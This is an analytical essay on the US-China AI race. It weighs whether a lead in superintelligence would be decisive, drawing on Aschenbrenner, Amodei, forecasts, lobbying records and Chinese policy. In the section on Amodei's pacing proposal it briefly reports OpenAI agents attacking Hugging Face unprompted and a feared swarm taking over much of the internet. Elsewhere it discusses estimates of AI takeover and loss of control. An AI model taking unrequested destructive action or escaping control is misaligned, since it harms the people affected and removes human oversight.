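# The US-China AI race and whether a lead in superintelligence can be decisive

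## The claim that the loser can never catch up

The "AI race" is the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Private companies do most of the building, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. In past competitions over new technologies, the country that came second often bought, copied or reinvented the technology some years later. Many American officials, company heads and writers think AI will be different. They expect the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system to gain a lead its rival can never close, and conclude that the United States must move fast.

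Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little without the definition it uses. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Many writers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI builds better AI. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* traces the phrase "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought a superhuman machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

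Four more terms concern how a developer gets ahead or catches up. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Export controls are US and allied limits on selling China advanced chips and the tools for making them. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities, usually for much less than it cost to develop them the first time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) are public, so anyone, including a rival, can download and run it.

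### Two statements of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the starkest version of the claim in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the United States could make up elsewhere for falling behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth, but not for falling behind in superintelligence. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working on every other technology at once, he wrote, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a small time lead (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) becomes a large capability lead (how much more the leader's systems can do at the same moment).

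He thinks a lead of one to three years could decide a war, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid. In explaining why he expects no safety treaty between Washington and Beijing to hold, he therefore writes that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He supposes that both governments would see the stakes this way, and that each would fear the other was about to break out of the agreement.

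Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a more cautious version of this claim in an argument about export controls on chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and the share price of the American chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%. The controls looked pointless if a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier at low cost. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. He argued that results improve smoothly with spending on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An idea that halves the cost lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million, but developers spend the savings on a better model.

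Amodei expected this to continue until someone built AI that outdoes almost everyone at almost everything, which would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar; if not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. In that case, he thought it at least possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can eventually help make smarter AI.

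In a pitch to investors, Anthropic said that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The news site TechCrunch reported the pitch, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it. The argument about countries uses the same reasoning.

### The argument in five premises

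Amadori and colleagues call this family of views the dominance doctrine and set it out in steps. First, AI takes over most AI research. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace of progress, which depends instead on how good a developer's AI already is. The developer with the better AI therefore improves faster, and even a small gap widens. Next, the leader applies its AI to weapons and industry. Finally, it stops every other AI programme by force or the threat of force, which makes its position permanent. The version of the argument below includes the assumptions behind these steps.

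1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. The rival is racing for it.
3. The first builder's lead will last or grow.
4. The first builder can turn that lead into domination.
5. The first builder keeps control of its AI, and others do not stop it.

Therefore the country should go faster.

"Domination" in premise 4 means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly enough technological and other superiority to rule the world. A person can accept some of the premises and reject others, and all five are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all five together about one chance in three. That might still be enough to act on when the stakes are this high, but people usually state the conclusion with much more confidence.

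The list leaves out the value judgement that domination by one's own country would be good, or at least better than the alternative. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the argument into four theses, one of which is this judgement. The others are that an AI conferring such an advantage is possible, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best bet even after rivals react. He observes that people usually argue only about the last of these. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both make the value judgement, mostly by describing what they want to prevent. Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robot police and mass surveillance would make a dictatorship permanent. Amodei points to the Chinese government's human rights violations and its aggression abroad, and says that the aim is to deny it military dominance, not the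 benefits of AI in medicine or science.

On the five premises themselves the two men differ more than their shared conclusion about American leadership would suggest.

Aschenbrenner asserts premises 1 and 4 outright, predicting AGI around 2027 and a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He adopts premise 2 as a working assumption, writing of "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI and judging it prudent to plan for a full Chinese effort. He also asserts premise 3, but other parts of the same chapter are in tension with it. He expected American algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but warned that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal them. A thief who took the finished model could start its own intelligence explosion and, with less caution, overtake the original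 builder. So by his own account, the lead lasts only if the leader can keep its algorithms and models secret.

He does not assume premise 5 either. He says that keeping control of superhuman AI might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and that a country about to lose would have a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres first. To address the first danger, he proposes a lead of about two years, part of which the leader could spend on safety. If the lead were only two months, he expects that both sides would race through the intelligence explosion without stopping. To prevent an attack, he would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

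Amodei gives a date for premise 1, saying such AI was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He says little about premise 2. He calls China a serious competitor and asks whether it can get the chips, but he does not discuss whether its government wants superintelligence. He offers premise 3 as a possibility and adds that nobody can be sure a world with only one AI power would last. He also hedges premise 4, saying the United States and its allies "might" take a commanding and long-lasting lead. His bipolar case complicates that premise, because he thinks China could come out ahead with AI that is only as good as its rival's, by putting more talent and money into military uses and drawing on its larger industrial base. If he is right, the outcome does not depend only on who has the better AI. Premise 5, about control of the AI, is missing from the essay, which is about chips, though Amodei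 has discussed control elsewhere. Amadori and colleagues treat this premise as the dividing line between those who expect the winner to dominate and those who expect the winner, along with everyone else, to lose control to its AI.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei moves straight from the premises to "go faster". Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is that American companies lock down their secrets, and Amodei's is for tighter export controls. When Amodei wrote, the controls already covered Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips, and he wanted to add the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China. Both measures protect a lead by holding the follower back, and a country could adopt them without speeding up its own work.

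### How soon

The fastest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion in that year. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65% (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*). In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in its dates. The forecasters then moved their dates because of a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,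 which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the study's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, so outsiders cannot check it. The forecasts also call for some caution because the group has moved its dates in both directions within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

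Three months earlier, a much longer wait had looked quite possible even within this group. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. His odds also assumed that development went as fast as was technically feasible, so any deliberate delay would push the dates later. Sceptics of the fast forecasts doubt that speed on well-specified tests carries over to ordinary, untidy research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that it mostly has not, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends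 predict, and the gap widened between June and October 2026. Mowshowitz, who takes METR's result seriously, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On this evidence, premise 1 is a serious enough possibility for the next few years to plan for, but it is not yet an established fact.

People can accept the premise without accepting the conclusion. Lifland and colleagues followed their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, expects much faster progress within a year or two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. He and Aschenbrenner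 agree that superintelligence may be close, and both doubt that a developer in a hurry would keep control of it. Aschenbrenner wants a longer lead over China to address this, while Christiano would start by slowing down.

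## How the claim is used to argue for speed

The framing of American and Chinese AI development as a race, with a finish line and one winner, dates from about 2017. American companies and officials warned of such a race years before many of them spoke of superintelligence. People who use the framing have changed their definition of winning several times.

### From China's 2017 plan to "whoever wins AI wins"

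In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both episodes, the second based on reporting by the *New Yorker*.

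In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against regulation. He was testifying to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. He warned that if Congress restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His argument was about commercial products and did not depend on AGI.

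The idea that winning the AI race would be decisive reached the government later. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked the government to increase Pentagon spending on AI fivefold and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years, according to Transformer, three ideas became popular among officials: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, found Biden's officials "unusually blunt in private" about wanting above all to keep China from getting there first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan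 Project-like" programme to build AGI.

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", with a code that linked to a five-point plan. DeepSeek released R1 the same week. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) treats the comparison as a sign of how old this kind of alarm is. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety.

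That spring the industry's allies campaigned for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes some of their slogans, including an advertisement's warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", with "global dominance" as the goal.

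By then the goal of the race had changed again. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American chips, software and standards instead of Chinese ones. Winning in this sense would mean holding a large market share, which a competitor can win back.

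In 2026 the framing spread to new disputes. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres, which the experts consulted thought far-fetched. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, at an event on export controls, Senator Jim Banks called the race moral as well as economic and military (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). The slogan could refer to winning a market or to winning superintelligence, so Trump did not have to choose between them.

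### Three demands

People who invoke the race mostly ask for fewer domestic rules, more chips and electricity at home, or fewer chips for China. Some of these demands depend more than others on the claim that the loser can never catch up.

The case against AI rules relies most on the claim. Safety rules slow companies down, but a short delay is a catastrophe only if China is racing for the same thing, the first to arrive keeps the lead, and the lead brings domination (premises 2, 3 and 4). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed this reasoning to its conclusion when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the lead would not be decisive, legislators can weigh a month's delay to American companies against the harm a rule prevents. Arbel and Tokson point out that governments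 already do this for medicines, cars and power plants. Some objections to AI rules would still hold. For example, complying with many different state laws is expensive whether or not China is competing, though a single federal law would also solve that problem.

The demand for chips and power is easier to defend without the claim that a lead would be decisive. Arbel and Tokson reject the race framing, but they think a sustainable American lead could well depend on chip design, data centres and power generation, and that an industrial policy for these is reasonable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress much the same, while arguing that the long-run winner would be the country that best turns AI into broad economic gains. Whether a lead would be decisive matters more for how much the country should spend and what it should give up. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion-dollar build-out.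 OpenAI, in its comments on the Action Plan, cited China as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. The case for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project also depends on premise 1, because the programme would be a poor use of money if superintelligence were decades away.

The case for limiting China's chips depends on the assumption that a lead can be protected, which is part of premise 3, but not on the assumption that the lead would bring domination. A government can refuse to sell a rival something useful for weapons without believing that it will decide every future war. But a government that drops the idea of a decisive prize can also argue for selling. If winning means that the world uses American technology, then each chip sold in China is a gain, which is roughly what Nvidia and David Sacks have argued. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025)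 describes how the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China around the time it published "Winning the Race", which annoyed many national security experts. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, 2025) reports that Amodei told an audience in September 2025 that selling such chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". It also reports that Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world.

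So the same slogan supports selling chips to China and refusing to sell them.

### Who benefits from the framing

In an April 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced how technology companies have invoked China in public, including in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and which policies the companies wanted at the time. One of the four summarised the paper for Transformer, which Hashim edits. The summary presents this record alongside government contracts, appointments and political spending.

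AI companies and investors often invoke competition with China when they lobby on AI policy. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group with funding from Meta ran television advertisements about America's "competitive edge". Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it says would help China gain AI superiority. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at the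 think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that almost any proposal could succeed if its backers tied it to China.

This is good evidence that companies use the framing when it suits them, but weaker evidence of their motives. A company would run the same advertisement whether or not it believed the claim, and the summary acknowledges that some advocates have legitimate concerns. The intelligence official's remark about Altman's sales pitch comes closest to showing a motive, but it is one person's judgement of one conversation.

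This kind of record also can't show how much the framing achieved. It collects cases where companies invoked China, so there is no comparison with similar lobbying that left China out. The outcomes were mixed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state later enacted SB 53, a lighter safety law, and the moratorium lost by 98 votes. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. ChatGPT appeared and drones changed the war in Ukraine during those years, so the budget might well have grown without any lobbying.

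The publication also has a stake, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the research institutes behind the Biden-era export controls. Everyone in this argument has some interest in the outcome, so the premises have to be judged on other evidence.

### A rivalry or a race

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, criticize the description of AI development as a race. They argue that the space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but that AI has no such endpoint because capabilities keep accumulating. In their view, a country could win permanently only by disabling its rival for good, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They argue that officials who mean this should tell the public.

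This argument works well against officials who say "finish line" when they mean market share, but less well against Aschenbrenner, who specifies an actual finish line. The dominance doctrine described in the previous section ends with the leader stopping every other AI programme by force or threat, which is almost exactly the victory that Arbel and Tokson describe. They agree with Aschenbrenner about what winning would take, but disagree with him about whether anyone could or should do it.

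Arbel and Tokson's second objection is that speeding up helps the follower. Developers gain from one another's progress through publication, imitation, hiring and theft, an effect economists call spillover. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that a model could become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answered. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they depend on factories and know-how that nobody can download. But much of the American lead in AI is a lead in chips, so this exception covers part of it.

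They also worry that describing AI development as a race creates one. Each side sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and invests more, a pattern international relations scholars call the security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the story takes hold. The paper quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

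Defenders of the framing answer that the stakes are already real. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports on a hearing where Representative John Moolenaar argued that China is desperate for American chips because AI is changing how countries fight wars and how companies and governments work. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch said at the same hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher".

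Many critics accept a good part of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real and the risks genuine, but doubts that the race has a finish line that would give the winner a permanent advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks it would be reckless for the United States to give up AI development and hope that its rivals did the same. If China builds better drones, America needs defences against them. Arbel and Tokson write that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", although they think deploying it before anyone can control it would be suicidal. The defenders are right that there is a rivalry and that falling far behind would be dangerous. This justifies keeping up, but it does not show that a few months' delay would be fatal, and the campaign against safety rules depends on that claim.

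### What safety rules would cost

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate the delay in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepts the race for the sake of argument and starts from compute. He thinks the United States has about ten times as much as China, an advantage he takes to be worth one to two years.

He then estimates what the rules would cost. The bills he had in mind, mainly SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend by his estimate $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told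 him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. The total of about 2% would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8 times.

He also considers a bad case in which ten rules each add 10% to the cost of training, doubling it. He equates ten times the compute with one to two years, so each case can be roughly converted into time if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time.

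| Change | Compute lead left | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Rules double training costs | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| The US sells China advanced chips | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expected the United States to add about ten times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling continued, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of good chips. These are yearly additions, so the total US lead would fall to about twofold only if the policy lasted several years. Even so, Alexander's comparison is a problem for anyone who opposes safety rules for fear of China but supports selling it chips, as David Sacks did.

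The weakest step is treating delay as a percentage of cost. If a rule made a company hold back a finished model for three months, it would take three months off the lead however much compute the company had. That is an eighth of a two-year lead, but most of a four-month lead, which was the gap between o1 and R1. Alexander's 1% figure also rests on a few informal conversations. It could be several times too low without changing his conclusion about the bills he discusses, but it does not apply to rules meant to slow development.

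He also admits that rules on how schools, hospitals and businesses use AI could do more damage than rules on its developers, because China's best chance lies in putting AI to use. He cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires institutions that use AI to make decisions to check for discrimination every year, but he does not try to measure this damage. He argues that some safety rules, however, would lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking AI chips would make the chips harder to smuggle. The fear that disclosure and testing rules would make the US lose to China therefore looks greatly exaggerated.

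### Spending the lead on safety

In September 2026, Amodei went much further than those bills and called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

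He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that current models can teach them a lot, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

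China's progress limits the second step. In a passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore treats the lead as time that can be used for safety. Aschenbrenner had the same idea, but he wanted to build up the lead first and use it during the intelligence explosion, while Amodei wanted to start using it right away. This reasoning also explains why someone who wants to slow down campaigns for export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's conditions: limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Each of these would lengthen the lead and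 so allow more time for safety.

In January 2025 Amodei thought that China could come out ahead even if its AI was only as good as America's, because of its industrial base. If so, the United States cannot safely use up its whole lead under this plan, because the two countries would then be level. Alexander estimates the lead at one to two years, which is also how much time Amodei would like to gain. The plan could safely gain that much time only if the lead is longer than Alexander estimates or if China slows down too.

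Bauschard asks what the lead consists of. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, so how much a lead allows a country to slow down depends on which of these is measured. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey Beijing.

Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal. Opponents raised the objection that Amodei had tried to answer, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony. That reaction is a bad sign for the third step. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was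 dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's motives are open to question whether it wants to slow down or speed up.

Trump's refusal left room for some checks. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures monitor the companies but do not limit how fast they develop AI.

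By November, Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and general pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with outside evaluators. The first three elements resemble the light rules that Alexander's 2% estimate covers. The last two are meant to slow development, and his estimate doesn't cover them. Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The strength of that reason depends on whether China is trying to build it first.

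## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence now, though many politicians in Washington speak as if China were already trying to build it first. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both allow that China might try. Several Chinese companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, and the government could change its mind.

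### What counts as racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing in a way that evidence can test. A country races to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers, including safety rules, and tries to slow its rival's developers. The definition also covers superintelligence, because the target can be any AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

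But a race needs a finish line. Nobody speaks of a GDP race, they point out, because economic growth doesn't have one. If AI offers no decisive advantage, the country that comes second can still catch up later, which makes losing much less frightening.

This excludes a good deal of what people call the AI race. Alibaba and its competitors fight over customers, but several of them can profit at once. Armed forces also want AI for purposes that have nothing to do with AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, believes China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies. Fairly narrow systems might be enough for that. Countries also compete to put AI to work in the most factories, offices and hospitals. China competes in all these ways, and some of them make it a more dangerous rival,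 but a country could do all of this without trying to reach superintelligence first.

The definition depends on motives, which outsiders can't observe, so they can only judge whether a government behaves as a racing one would. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many frontier models. They concluded that there was no race yet, because all this would be unlikely in a real one. The United States doesn't clearly behave like a racing government either, since a government set on slowing its rival would not loosen its chip controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington has done so repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

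### What the Chinese government asks for

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy. Its numerical targets are for the adoption of AI devices and agents, which the government wants to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy also aims for China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. These would be odd measures of progress for leaders who expected AI to give one country control of the world within a few years. However, any adoption policy would set adoption targets, so documents that set priorities for the whole country are better evidence.

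In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee issued its recommendations for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030. It called for full implementation of the AI Plus initiative and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI. That phrase refers to the use of AI in industry, although it sounds like the language of a race. Xi Jinping had similarly told the Politburo in April 2025 that China's AI should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications.

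One official statement, however, could mean that China's leadership is pursuing AGI. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and in the same sentence asked officials to guard against the risks. The phrase is the Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. The statement shows that the leadership noticed the technology quickly, but it is too ambiguous to show that they adopted AGI as a goal.

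Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reviewed Chinese policy for The Wire China in 2025. They found that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether those leaders considered it desirable. Most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. The leadership wanted AI to bring economic growth that depended less on cheap exports.

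Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judge that Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched the performance of Western frontier models in 2024. If the Chinese government had wanted to reach AGI first, it would then have had good reason to concentrate money and chips on these companies. Instead, it promoted adoption harder through AI Plus and tried to increase the supply of compute and data for small firms as well as large ones.

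The Wire China article also describes steps on safety. The State Council had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and a major party resolution in 2024 proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025, Chinese researchers and policy specialists, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In July, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. These steps suggest that the government doesn't avoid everything that might slow its developers, but a government that hoped to win the race could still take them. They are weaker evidence than the spending choices because most were proposals or new organisations, and none forced a company to hold back a model.

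Chinese chip purchases are another clue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, China is giving up some speed now for independence later, which makes much more sense for a country that expects a long competition than for one that thinks the contest will be over in two years.

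### What the companies say

Chinese AI companies sound more like American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Zhipu and Moonshot also say they are aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only the starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether China is racing, but cites as possible counterevidence an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

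It would be inconsistent to treat such statements as proof that OpenAI is racing and ignore them when they come from Alibaba. Still, a company that wants to build superintelligence may not be making its decisions with the aim of building it before the Americans. Wu also had a commercial reason to predict that AI will transform everything, since Alibaba rents out computing power and the forecast gives customers a reason to rent more of it.

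These companies' openness with their models is harder to reconcile with a race. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released leading open-weight models, which their American competitors can study and build on. But a follower has less to lose from this than a leader, because it gives away little that the leader doesn't already have, and it gains users, outside developers and goodwill. The Wire China article predicts that the government will keep supporting openness for these reasons. A Chinese company that moved clearly ahead might be less willing to share its models, so openness is better evidence about the present than about what China would do with a lead.

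### What China spends

Private investment figures make China's AI effort look smaller than it is. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, but these figures mainly cover money that investors put into young companies. They leave out what large companies spend on their own data centres, and they would miss most of the cost of DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and was funded by it. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year.

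State money is harder to count. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Such funds often combine money from central government, local governments, state companies and private investors. The headline sum may be a target that the fund takes years to raise and spend, and the same yuan can be counted twice if one fund invests in another. The state also helps in ways that hardly appear in the accounts as AI spending, such as cheap land and electricity, loans from state banks, and vouchers that let small firms rent computing power.

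Estimates that include state spending are therefore much higher. In mid-2025 Bank of America expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with the government providing up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion). That upper estimate for government spending is more than six times the Stanford figure for private investment the year before, though the two measure different things. American companies were still spending more. The Wire China article puts the combined investment of the leading frontier companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

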